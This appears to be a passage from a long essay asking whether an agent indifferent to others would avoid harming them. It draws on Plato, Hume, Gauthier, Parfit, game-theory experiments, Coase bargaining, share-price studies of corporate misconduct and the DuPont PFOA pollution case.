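An aggressor can also profit from a reputation for cruelty, as a protection racket does. Hobbes observed that being loved or feared by many people is a form of power, because either brings a man "the assistance and service of many". He added that people honour a great and difficult action as a sign of power, whether or not it is just.

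Suppose a moneylender has 20 borrowers who each owe him 20, and one of them defaults. Burning down the defaulter's shop would cost the lender 10 and recover nothing, so a lender who does not care about others would not do it if nobody would hear about it. But if news of the fire reduces the chance of default for each of the other 19 borrowers from 15% to 5%, it saves him an average of 19 × 0.1 × 20 = 38. This is more than the fire costs, so concern for his reputation leads him to burn the shop.

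This reputation can fade like the restaurant's. If borrowers cannot tell arson from an accident, they will eventually work out whether he is as vengeful as he seems. To prevent that, he may make sure everyone knows who started the fire, provided the police cannot prove it.

The lender's frightened borrowers may also look for a gentler one. If each borrower's future business is worth 9 to him, his net gain of 28 from the fire covers the loss of three borrowers but not four. Burning shops is therefore most profitable for a lender whose borrowers have nowhere else to go.

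## What if the agent would not be caught?

The threat of retaliation or a lost reputation restrains an indifferent agent only if somebody might find out what it did. If nobody will, it does harm whenever it gains more than it loses by acting, so the indifferent mill owner dumps his waste. Since Plato posed the problem in the second book of the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC, philosophers have looked for some other reason for such an agent to refrain.

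### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of King Gyges. The shepherd climbs into a chasm after an earthquake, takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that turning it makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to the palace, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would behave the same way.

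The story supports a theory about where justice comes from, which Davis explains in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism* (2017). According to Glaucon, most people believe that doing injustice is good and suffering it is bad, and that the harm of suffering it far outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who cannot do injustice without risking suffering it therefore agree not to do it to each other. Someone who could take what he liked without consequences would be mad to join the agreement.

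Glaucon also wants to stop Socrates from defending justice by appealing to its rewards, so he asks him to compare a perfectly unjust man whom everyone believes to be just with a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. The unjust man can do business with anyone and marry into any family. The just man's neighbours whip, rack, blind and finally impale him. Socrates has to show that the just man is nevertheless better off.

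Glaucon's claim is probably too strong as a prediction about people. A mill owner who cares enough about the farm carts his waste away even with the ring on, while an indifferent owner dumps it, as Glaucon expects, unless dumping has some drawback for him other than a penalty. Davis considers the reply that being just might be one of a person's own interests, and rejects it as circular. The reply also wouldn't apply to an indifferent agent, because an agent that wants to be just already has a limit on what it will do to others.

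Some ancient philosophers objected that no such ring exists. The Roman writer Cicero thought the question was what they would do if they could hide their actions, and that their objection missed this. Some real cases come close anyway, such as a firm that thinks no inspector can detect what it does.

Socrates's answer takes up most of the *Republic*. He divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. Reason rules the other two in a just person but has lost control of them in an unjust one. Socrates therefore considers injustice a kind of disease, and he argues that the man who abuses the ring has made himself a slave to his appetites. He also calculates that a just king lives 729 times more pleasantly than a tyrant.

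Plato's claim that unjust people are enslaved by their appetites fits an impulsive criminal better than the indifferent agent. A patient agent that harms others only when it gains by doing so has its appetites under control. Plato would say that reason still does not rule such an agent, because he thought that reason knows and loves what is good, as well as working out how to get things. But then the agent's soul is damaged only by a standard that the agent doesn't share. A zealot who would die to keep his temple standing would presumably accept a damaged soul for the same purpose, and a machine that makes paperclips has no appetites that could enslave it.

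### Hume's sensible knave

An agent does not need a magic ring to avoid being caught if it chooses carefully when to do harm. In section 9 of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and that no society could survive without respect for property, but who notices that a particular fraud could make him much richer without noticeably damaging society. He therefore follows the general rule but "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

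Hume thought that every virtue benefits the person who has it, with the possible exception of justice. He gave the knave three answers. Honest people have peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction. Knaves who mean to cheat in moderation are eventually tempted too far, and nobody trusts them again. And even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws", although the best pleasures, such as conversation and study, cost almost nothing.

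The warning about temptation applies more to weak people than to an agent that pursues its ends well. Such an agent would cheat only when the odds were good enough. It might misjudge them, but that is a reason to be cautious rather than honest. The other two answers appeal to pleasures that only some people feel. Hume recognized this, and admitted that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be difficult to find one that convinces him. He added that a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost "a considerable motive to virtue", and that we can expect him to behave accordingly.

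Hume did not think many people were like this, because he believed everyone has at least a little benevolence. He also argued that a person who could design his own character would choose to be benevolent, since kindness is pleasant to feel and to remember, and earns other people's goodwill. That is good advice for someone who wants a happy life, but an agent with some other goal would choose whatever character best served that goal. Hume's argument would persuade such an agent only if an honest character were useful to it.

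### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that an honest character is useful even to someone who cares nothing for others. Hobbes had told his Foole that someone who broke his word would be found out afterwards. Gauthier accepted that a breach might stay secret and be profitable, but argued that other people can partly tell what an agent is like before they deal with it, and will keep a likely cheat out of mutually beneficial bargains.

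Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does what benefits it most at the time, so it cheats whenever it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even when it would gain more by cheating, and refuses to cooperate with everyone else. Both can be completely indifferent to their partners.

Suppose agents meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. An agent gets 1 if it exploits its partner, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both cheat and 0 if its partner exploits it. If agents could read each other perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and get 2/3, while straightforward maximizers would find no one to exploit and get 1/3. Straightforward maximizers would do better if agents could not read each other at all. Gauthier thought people are between these extremes, and called them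 "translucent".

Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise both cheat. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, it is taken in with probability q, and otherwise both cheat. A constrained maximizer can then expect

r[p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3] + (1 − r)[q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1/3] = 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

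and a straightforward maximizer can expect

r[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/3] + (1 − r) × 1/3 = 1/3 + 2rq/3

Subtracting 1/3 from each and multiplying by 3, constraint pays when

rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq

which simplifies to

p/q > 1 + 1/r

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.3 |
| nearly 100% | 2 |

For example, suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and p is 0.8. If q is 0.2, constrained maximizers do better, averaging 0.433 against 0.4 for straightforward maximizers. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained average falls to 0.417 and the straightforward average rises to 0.433, so straightforward maximizers do better.

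The formula shows only when it is useful to be constrained, so Gauthier also claims that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. A constrained maximizer therefore acts rationally when it keeps an agreement that it could have broken in secret. The ring of Gyges would not change this, because it hides what an agent does after the bargain, not what kind of agent it was when the bargain was made. Glaucon's example of the perfectly unjust man is harder to answer, because that man hides his character too.

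The formula also treats the rest of the population as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may hold only for one agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and not for a group of agents who are all choosing rationally. If p/q is 4, an agent does better by being constrained only if more than a third of the others are constrained. If agents can change, the constrained ones will therefore disappear when their share is below a third, and the cheats will disappear when it is above. A society of indifferent agents could end up honest or dishonest, and nobody in a wholly dishonest one would gain by being the first to reform.

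### How well people spot a cheat

Whether constraint benefits an agent also depends on how well people can tell who will cooperate. In the best-known experiment, from 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 students into groups of three strangers, who talked for half an hour. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and nothing, which are three times Gauthier's numbers. The students' guesses about what the other two had chosen were more accurate than chance.

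Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two replications by other researchers and three of their own, for a total of 1,368 guesses. They left out players who openly said they would cheat, since anyone can predict those. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner cheated. But in one of their own experiments players showed no ability to predict, and in another the odds were four times as high, although those players knew their partners would learn what they had done.

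To put this in Gauthier's terms, suppose people trust 75% of the partners who deserve it, which is odds of 3 to 1. Dividing by 2.2 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 for trusting a cheat, so q is 58%. Two honest agents cooperate only if each trusts the other. If their judgments are independent, p is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, and p/q is slightly below 1. If each trusts the other exactly when the other trusts them, p is 75% and p/q is still only 1.3. More suspicious people would do a little better on this second assumption, but at this level of accuracy they could never get the ratio above 2.2, and Gauthier needs 3 when half the population is constrained.

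An agent that gave no weight to its partners would therefore not have gained from constraint in these experiments. If judgments were independent, the odds would have to be about 7 times as high, instead of 2.2 times, for such an agent to gain from constraint even among people who were nearly all constrained, and about 11 times as high if only half were. Sparks and colleagues also found that players predicted cooperation too often, which helps cheats.

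People may be even worse at reading strangers when they are not thinking about being cheated. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students talk in threes for ten minutes before telling them about the game. About two thirds of the students' choices were to cooperate, but the students could not tell which. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to untrustworthiness, including crossed arms and touching one's face, did not predict cheating either. Strangers who watched a recording, without knowing that a game would follow, came closer to beating chance than the students did. The games announced in advance are a better test of Gauthier's argument, though, because people usually know when they are about to make a bargain.

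People may also learn something from a quick glance. In an experiment reported in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, people took 3 to 4 seconds to guess whether a stranger had chosen to split a prize or try to take it all, and were right more often than not. But they expected men to cooperate less than women, and on television shows with the same rules young men do cooperate less than young women. Some of their success may therefore have come from knowing how groups differ, which would not help them tell which young men would cooperate.

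All these results come from strangers who had talked for half an hour at most and were playing for small sums. Friends and long-standing business partners are probably better at guessing whether the other will cooperate, but the evidence is thin. The few players who already knew each other guessed perfectly in one experiment that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed, and no better than chance in another. But many of the students who cooperated may have done so because they liked their partners. If people are detecting warmth, an indifferent agent that had sincerely become a constrained maximizer might still look like a cheat, and so lose the bargains that were supposed to make constraint worthwhile.

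### Seeming honest

An agent would do better still if it seemed constrained but cheated. In the earlier population, where half are constrained, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximizer averages 0.433. A cheat who fools honest partners 20% of the time averages 0.4, but one who fools them 40% of the time averages 0.467. Anyone in this population who can fool honest partners more than 30% of the time does better by cheating, so Gauthier's argument is weakest for skilled liars.

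Gauthier first replied that people are too translucent to keep up such a deception. He also thought that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at detecting cheats. But cheats have just as good a reason to get better at hiding. Manson and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that such an arms race could lead to a mix of frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation, in which case some cheats would always do well.

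Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive each other, and suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would still outweigh the disadvantages of keeping promises. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asks what those benefits could be for someone who can get away with insincerity. Gauthier could cite peace of mind, as Hume did, but Parfit thinks this is not enough, and it is certainly not enough for an agent that does not feel guilty.

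### Why keep the promise?

Suppose others can tell well how the agent is disposed to act, and it has become a constrained maximizer. Its partner has just cooperated, and it could now cheat without anyone knowing. Parfit accepts that the disposition was worth acquiring, but denies that this makes acting on the disposition rational.

He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's characters. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. This works until the first, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second can hand over the coconut or act on his useful disposition and die.

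Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later retreated to the view that one should act on a disposition only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then changed the example to challenge this view. In the new version, the disposition saved the man's life years ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better overall, so the revised view still implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die minutes before he would have been rescued.

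Gauthier could revise his view again and say that an act is rational only if the disposition behind it is useful at the time of acting. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But the argument about promises would then fail, because once the partner has cooperated, an agent that can cheat quickly and secretly no longer benefits from being trustworthy. It would do better to lose the disposition for a few minutes and then recover it.

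Gauthier answers Hume's knave that a constrained maximizer's disposition prevents her from taking advantage of the exceptions, and that she is right to think it would be irrational to do so. Parfit replies that being unable to overcome a disposition does not make it rational to act on it. If the man on the island could not bring himself to hand over the coconut, that would explain why he died, but it would not make his refusal rational.

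Parfit seems right about this. But whether an indifferent agent would cheat depends on whether it can drop its disposition when the time comes, not on whether we call cheating rational. Duncan MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, considers the possibility that a disposition is a mechanism the agent cannot switch off, like a reflex. Such an agent will keep its promise whatever it would then prefer, much as the farmer's automatic device breaks the sluice. If the agent can reconsider, it will choose the disposition that is best from then on, which is the disposition to cheat.

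In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) calls this the reversion problem. It also undermines the original bargain, because a partner who can foresee the change of mind will not cooperate. Gauthier replied, in correspondence with MacIntosh, that an agent whose commitments lapse in this way does not have the most useful way of deliberating, since others would know that its commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks the agent would need to do more than resolve to deliberate differently, because its desires are unchanged and give it reason to cheat as soon as the partner has cooperated.

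In 1994 Gauthier changed his theory to say that an agent should keep a commitment only if it still expects to end up better off than if it had never made the commitment. Suppose a partner cooperates first because he can see that the agent intends to cooperate in return. With the payoffs above, keeping the commitment gives the agent 2/3, whereas without the commitment both would have cheated and got 1/3. The agent should therefore keep it, although cheating would now bring 1. But the agent should not carry out a threat that has failed, because it would end up worse off than if it had never made the threat.

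Gauthier's later theory also rules out some promises that would be worth making. MacIntosh describes a partner who will cooperate first with 80% probability, but only if the agent is certain to cooperate afterwards whatever the partner does. In Gauthier's payoffs, this commitment is worth 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, compared with 1/3 without it. But one time in five the agent would have to cooperate with someone who had just cheated it, and would get nothing. The theory rules out the commitment because the agent would then be worse off than if it had made none. MacIntosh's more basic objection is that the reversion problem remains, because an agent that could get 2/3 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it still wants the 1.

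His own solution is for the agent to change what it wants. Cheating would bring it an extra 1/3, so it needs to start valuing keeping its promises at more than 1/3. It then keeps them because it wants to. It also will not want to change back at the last moment, since that would lead it to break its word, which it now dislikes. It has gained by the standard of its old desires, because it gets 2/3 instead of 1/3.

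Many philosophers would call it bad faith to adopt a desire because having it advances one's aims. MacIntosh argues that any theory that forbids this contains contradictory advice. Under such a theory, agents should do whatever advances their aims, which may include arranging to have different desires, but they should not form the intentions that would result.

MacIntosh and Parfit disagree about rationality but would predict much the same behaviour. Parfit also thinks that an agent should make itself trustworthy if it can and doing so would serve it best. So an indifferent agent may have a selfish reason to acquire a real attachment to keeping its word, but only if it can change its desires and others can see that it has changed them, which the experiments suggest is difficult. Even with this attachment, it would give no weight to its partner's welfare. It would have what Schmidtz calls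 respect, but only toward people with whom it makes agreements.

### The Lockean proviso

An agent that keeps its agreements could still rob people first and agree to peace afterwards. Gauthier tried to prevent this with the Lockean proviso, named after the English philosopher John Locke. It forbids an agent to make others worse off unless it must do so to avoid becoming worse off itself. "Worse off" here means worse off than if the agent and the other party had not interacted.

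Suppose a raider would have 10 a year and a farmer 20 if they left each other alone. The raider steals 6, at a cost to himself of 2, and the farmer spends 3 on fences that don't keep him out. That leaves the raider with 14 and the farmer with 11. If they made peace, they could start a joint business worth 10 a year. If they bargain from what they have now and split the gain equally, the raider gets 21.5 and the farmer 18.5. If they bargain from what they would have without the raids, as the proviso requires, the raider gets 15 and the farmer 25.

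| | Raider | Farmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave each other alone | 10 | 20 |
| Raids continue | 14 | 11 |
| Peace and business, bargaining from the raids | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| Peace and business, bargaining under the proviso | 15 | 25 |

Gauthier thinks that rational people will refuse to cooperate on terms that reward earlier violence. If the farmer will accept nothing but the proviso, the raider gets 15 by respecting it or 14 by continuing to raid, so he respects it. But the farmer loses 7.5 a year by turning down the less favourable bargain, and the raider may expect him to give in. The farmer could bind himself to refuse, but the raider could bind himself to accept no less than 21.5. If both do so, the raids go on. The raider has no reason, given his own aims, to prefer the proviso to the bargain that gives him more.

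If the business were worth only 6 a year, the raider would get 13 under the proviso, and he would reject those terms even if the farmer were certain to refuse any others. He respects the proviso only when cooperation is worth more to him than plunder.

Another difficulty is that Gauthier's principles are the ones people would choose in a fair bargain, and no such bargain has taken place. In 2013 he defended them by arguing that they bring society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This might persuade someone who already values such an association, but an indifferent agent has no reason to want one for its own sake.

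Even an agent that accepted the proviso could do a good deal of harm. If the farm did not exist, the mill's owner would save 10 by dumping his waste in the river. If he carts the waste away for the farm's sake, he is 10 worse off than he would be without a neighbour. On a literal reading, the proviso therefore allows him to dump, although this costs the farm 40. It does forbid him to pollute the river to make the farmer sell his land cheaply, because he could not gain that way if there were no farmer. But Gauthier meant the proviso to govern only dealings between people who intend to cooperate, so it does not protect a farmer whose cooperation the owner does not want.

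## What if the victims are outsiders?

Suppose the farmer cannot afford a lawsuit, does not dare touch the mill's sluice, and neither buys from the mill nor knows anyone who does. He is an outsider, someone the agent can harm but who has no dealings with it and cannot retaliate. As before, the mill's owner saves 10 by dumping his waste and ignores the farmer's loss of 40.

Economists call that loss an externality, meaning a loss that falls on people other than the one who chose the action. Dumping is also wasteful, because it leaves the mill and the farm together 30 worse off than carting would. They could therefore gain 30 between them by making a deal.

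### Paying the mill to stop

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people would reach such a deal if they could bargain at no cost and knew who had the right to do what. Suppose the law lets the owner dump. Stopping costs him 10 and is worth 40 to the farmer, so any payment between 10 and 40 leaves both better off, and at 25 each gains 15. If the law instead gives the farmer a right to clean water, the owner would have to pay at least 40 for permission to dump, which would save him only 10, so he carts the waste away. The river stays clean in both cases, and the law determines only whether the farmer or the owner pays for it.

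This bargain does not rely on the owner's conscience, so it works even if he is indifferent to the farmer. But it only reduces the harm. A farmer who pays 25 is still 25 worse off than if the mill had not harmed him, and he can make the bargain only if he has the money.

Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and it becomes harder when there are many victims. Suppose 40 small farms lose 1 each and the mill owner will stop dumping for 10. The farmers agree that everyone should put in 0.5, so 20 contributions are enough. One farmer's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly 19 of the other 39 pay. If each of them is as likely to pay as not, the chance of this is about one in eight, so he would pay 0.5 for an expected gain of about 0.125. A farmer who thinks only of himself keeps his money, and if enough of the others reason the same way, the dumping continues.

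The farmers could sign a contract that takes effect only if all 40 join. Nobody could then leave the cost to the others, but each could refuse to sign until the rest offered him better terms. Negotiating also takes time, and if that time costs each farm 0.8, the total of 32 is more than the 30 the deal would save.

Victims who don't know about the harm will not offer to pay the owner to stop. If the owner has a legal right to dump, he gains by telling the farmer what is in the water, because the farmer may then pay him to stop, but if he would have to pay damages, he gains by keeping quiet. A law that makes polluters liable can therefore make pollution harder to discover.

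People who are not yet born cannot bargain, and those who might bargain for them usually discount the future. If the waste will cost the farm 40 in fifty years, a farmer with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 counts that as about 3 today and will not pay the 10 that the owner wants. He may count it as nothing if he will be dead by then and does not care about whoever has the farm.

Paying can also make things worse. Suppose dumping costs the mill 1 more than carting, so an indifferent owner has no reason to dump. If the farmer does not know this and would pay 25 for clean water, the owner can threaten to dump and collect the money. If there are more farms downstream, he may carry out the threat once, at a cost of 1, so the other farmers believe him.

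The payment also gives the owner a reason to make his waste more harmful. Suppose dumping saves him 10 and costs the farmer 40. If they split the gain from a deal equally, the farmer pays him (10 + 40)/2 = 25 not to dump. If the owner can spend 2 on an additive that would raise the farmer's loss to 80, the payment rises to (10 + 80)/2 = 45, leaving him 18 better off. He still bears the farmer no ill will, and without the bargain the size of the farmer's loss would not matter to him.

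A right to clean water avoids this problem, because the farmer already owns the clean water and doesn't have to buy it. But the right helps him only if somebody enforces it.

### What share prices show

Customers and investors might deter firms from harming outsiders by leaving those that do. The trader who robbed a pedlar kept his partners, because they learned little from the robbery about how he would treat them. If customers and investors reason the same way, a firm should lose much more when it cheats its customers than when it harms strangers.

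Researchers test this by measuring how much value a firm's shares lose, relative to the rest of the market, around the time its misconduct becomes known. They then subtract fines and compensation from that loss. The remainder is roughly the value of the business that investors expect the firm to lose.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, did this for penalties that British regulators announced between 2001 and January 2011. In those years the regulators normally said nothing publicly until they had finished a case, then published the offence and the penalty together, so investors learned of both at once. Out of 341 announcements, they kept 40 that concerned listed firms and were not confounded by leaks or other news.

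In 26 of these cases the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products or by telling the market important news late. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for example by neglecting checks on money laundering or by trading shares to move their price.

| Whom the firm harmed | Cases | Change in share price | Fines and compensation | Change due to reputation |
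| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | +0.43% |

At these rates, a firm worth £1 billion that had harmed its customers would lose about £23 million on top of the £3 million it had to pay. The small rise after harm to third parties is not statistically significant, so those firms suffered no measurable loss of reputation. Regulators did not regard these offences as trivial. As a share of the firm's value, the average fine was slightly larger for harming third parties than for harming customers or investors.

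Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a modest loss, and the victims of money laundering are hard to identify, let alone sympathize with. Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may also have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing that affected them.

Pollution has more obvious victims, but the result is similar. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. According to a summary of the study by the investment firm Mirova, the sample had 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation reduced the share price by 1.69% on average. Where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, but the shares lost only 0.62%, which leaves no loss to attribute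 to reputation.

When the researchers left out cases that first became known at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their earlier work on fraud, where the victims do business with the firm, reputation accounted for over 90%.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They also found no significant reputational penalty in newer data. Legal penalties had grown in the meantime, but firms' market values had grown faster. Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens (2021), in *Shareholders and the environment*, reviewed more than 100 studies of how share prices respond to environmental news. Harmful events reduced prices by about 2% on average and by 0.6% in the median case. They concluded that these losses are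 far too small to discipline firms, apart from a few extreme cases.

Share prices are imperfect evidence because they reflect expected profits, so they fall if investors foresee a boycott but not if investors merely disapprove. The studies also cover only harms that somebody discovered and reported, which are presumably the most likely to hurt a firm's reputation. The average reputational loss across all harms to outsiders is therefore probably even closer to zero.

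Some outsiders, however, seem to have had protection. In *The Value of Names*, Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky studied firms named in media coverage of the assassination of mining activists. The victims often had no business with the firm, and the law rarely offered a remedy, yet the firms' shares fell and stayed down. The sample covers more than 350 killings over 20 years, according to the University of Oxford's *Murder is bad for business*. In a summary for ProMarket (2021), the researchers put the median loss in the days after a killing at over $100 million and stressed the media's role in making the information available.

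A company's name in a news report does not prove that the company ordered a murder. Investors may have sold their shares because the killing appalled them, or because they expected protests and trouble with lenders. In the second case, they were responding to other people's concern for the victims. A murder is also much easier to notice than a poison, because it happens on a particular day to an identifiable person and nobody doubts that it does harm.

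Even a firm that loses customers over its treatment of outsiders can win them back without helping the outsiders. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, studied how firms respond to an oil spill, a major labour verdict or something equally serious. The firms took more steps to improve their reputation, but these typically did nothing for the people affected, and most were aimed at consumers whatever the offence. New products may also win customers back. In a study that the Strategic Management Society (2024) describes, two or more real innovations helped to reverse a fall in sales after a scandal, while promotions and contests had little effect.

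### DuPont's choice

The American chemical company DuPont faced much the same choice as the mill's owner. From 1951 it used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used thousands of internal documents that came out in court to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew and what they stood to gain.

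By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit, but it did not alert the authorities or nearby residents.

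In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water in the area and found PFOA in it. That May the heads of nine business units met with scientific and legal staff to decide what to do. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but pay to control the emissions, or change nothing. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They decided to change nothing, and the company went on to more than double its production.

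Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, converting later sums into their value in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
| --- | --- |
| Profits from continuing to use PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Damage to the neighbours' health | at least $369 million |
| Legal sanctions that DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
| Building and running an incinerator to control the emissions | $18.8 million |

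The health figure is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out all damage to the environment. Even so, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm.

An indifferent company would instead have compared the cost of the incinerator with the sanctions. Assuming the incinerator would have prevented the sanctions, spending $18.8 million on it made financial sense only if the chance of having to pay $100 million was above 18.8/100, or about 19%. (Giving up PFOA altogether never made financial sense, since it would have meant losing $1.1 billion to avoid paying $100 million.) This calculation follows Becker's theory of crime, and it leaves out the $369 million.

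### What thirty-three years are worth

The sanctions look small in the table because they came late. DuPont agreed to pay about $470 million around 2005, in settlements with residents and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and another $670 million in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these sums at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt in 1984. At that rate, a dollar paid in 2005 was worth 14 cents in 1984, and a dollar paid in 2017 was worth less than 5 cents. The two rounds of payments were worth about $67 million and $31 million in 1984.

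An interest rate of 9.8% corresponds to a yearly discount factor of 0.91. An agent that patient would refrain from harm in most of the repeated games described earlier, where the penalty begins in the next round, but it has little reason to fear a penalty three decades away. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid everything ten years sooner, the sanctions would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and a 7.4% chance of paying them would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

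"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" cannot establish what probability the managers assigned to getting caught, or whether anyone did this calculation. It argues that the probability was hardly above 19%, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. First, Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, took up a local farming family's case. Second, people at DuPont wrote candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just ruled that people could claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Fourth, the residents' lawyers spent $70 million of settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people instead of handing it out. If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

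This argument is weaker than it looks, because its estimate covers only one way DuPont could have been punished. A leak, a different lawyer or a foreign study might have exposed the company instead. But DuPont had been releasing PFOA for 33 years without outsiders noticing, so a manager could reasonably have thought the chance of punishment was below one in five.

The 19% threshold also leaves out damage to the company's reputation. If managers had expected this damage to cost another $100 million in 1984 terms, the threshold would have fallen to about 9%.

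The documents do not show that senior managers knowingly decided to hurt anyone. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo left out important findings. DuPont's treatment of its workers is more revealing. It had set very low exposure limits for them, and the executives heard at the meeting that the company was meeting those limits. The memo contains no such assurance about the neighbours. Workers could quit or sue, while the neighbours did not know that PFOA existed. An indifferent employer would make this distinction, but so might managers who cared more about people they knew.

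### Why nothing stopped it

Litigation, regulation and reputation all failed in DuPont's case, mainly because they all depended on information that the company controlled. Each of the three has weaknesses, but most people expect one to work when the others fail.

People could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of. A DuPont lawyer ran workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA. When company scientists asked for money in 1991 to study its effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The first outsiders to suspect something were the Tennants, the farmers whom Bilott later represented. Their cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Shapira and Zingales think the public might still not know about PFOA if the company had lined that landfill.

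Regulators relied on what companies told them. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of substantial risk, and DuPont had most of the evidence. In 1991 the EPA offered companies a partial amnesty for late reports. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

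State regulators were little better. After the Tennants complained, DuPont and the regulator jointly appointed a team to investigate, which raised the acceptable level of PFOA from 1 to 150 parts per billion. The official who had signed the state's first agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry out that agreement.

DuPont's reputation was in little danger either. The company was the biggest employer in town, and the Tennants' fellow churchgoers shunned them for suing it. Local journalists avoided the story. National newspapers took it up only in the early 2000s, when court documents gave them proof. By then, most of the directors of 1984 had died or retired. Shareholders also had little reason to object to pollution that raised profits.

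Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. That would explain why investors reacted to the murder of activists but hardly react to most pollution.

### Strangers who punish

People sometimes punish an offender who has done nothing to them. In 2004 the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this with a game for three players. The first has 100 points and can share them with the second, who has none. The third, an observer, has 50 points and can use them to punish the first, who loses three points for each one used. An indifferent observer would never do this, because punishing uses up the observer's own points and brings nothing in return. But almost two thirds of the observers punished players who gave away less than half, and punished more severely the less those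 players gave.

However, the observers did not punish enough to deter an indifferent player. Keeping all 100 points instead of sharing them equally brings an extra 50, so an observer would have to spend about 17 points to cancel the gain. On average, observers spent less. In further experiments, Fehr and Fischbacher found that victims punished much more heavily than observers did, but this does little to protect victims who cannot punish.

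Later studies suggest that such protection is widespread but uneven. In 2006 Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported that people in all 15 societies they studied were willing to pay to punish unequal sharing, but the amount varied a great deal. The same year, Helen Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr described a similar experiment with indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. Observers there protected victims in their own group much more than victims in another, so a victim who is an outsider to both the observer and the offender can expect less help.

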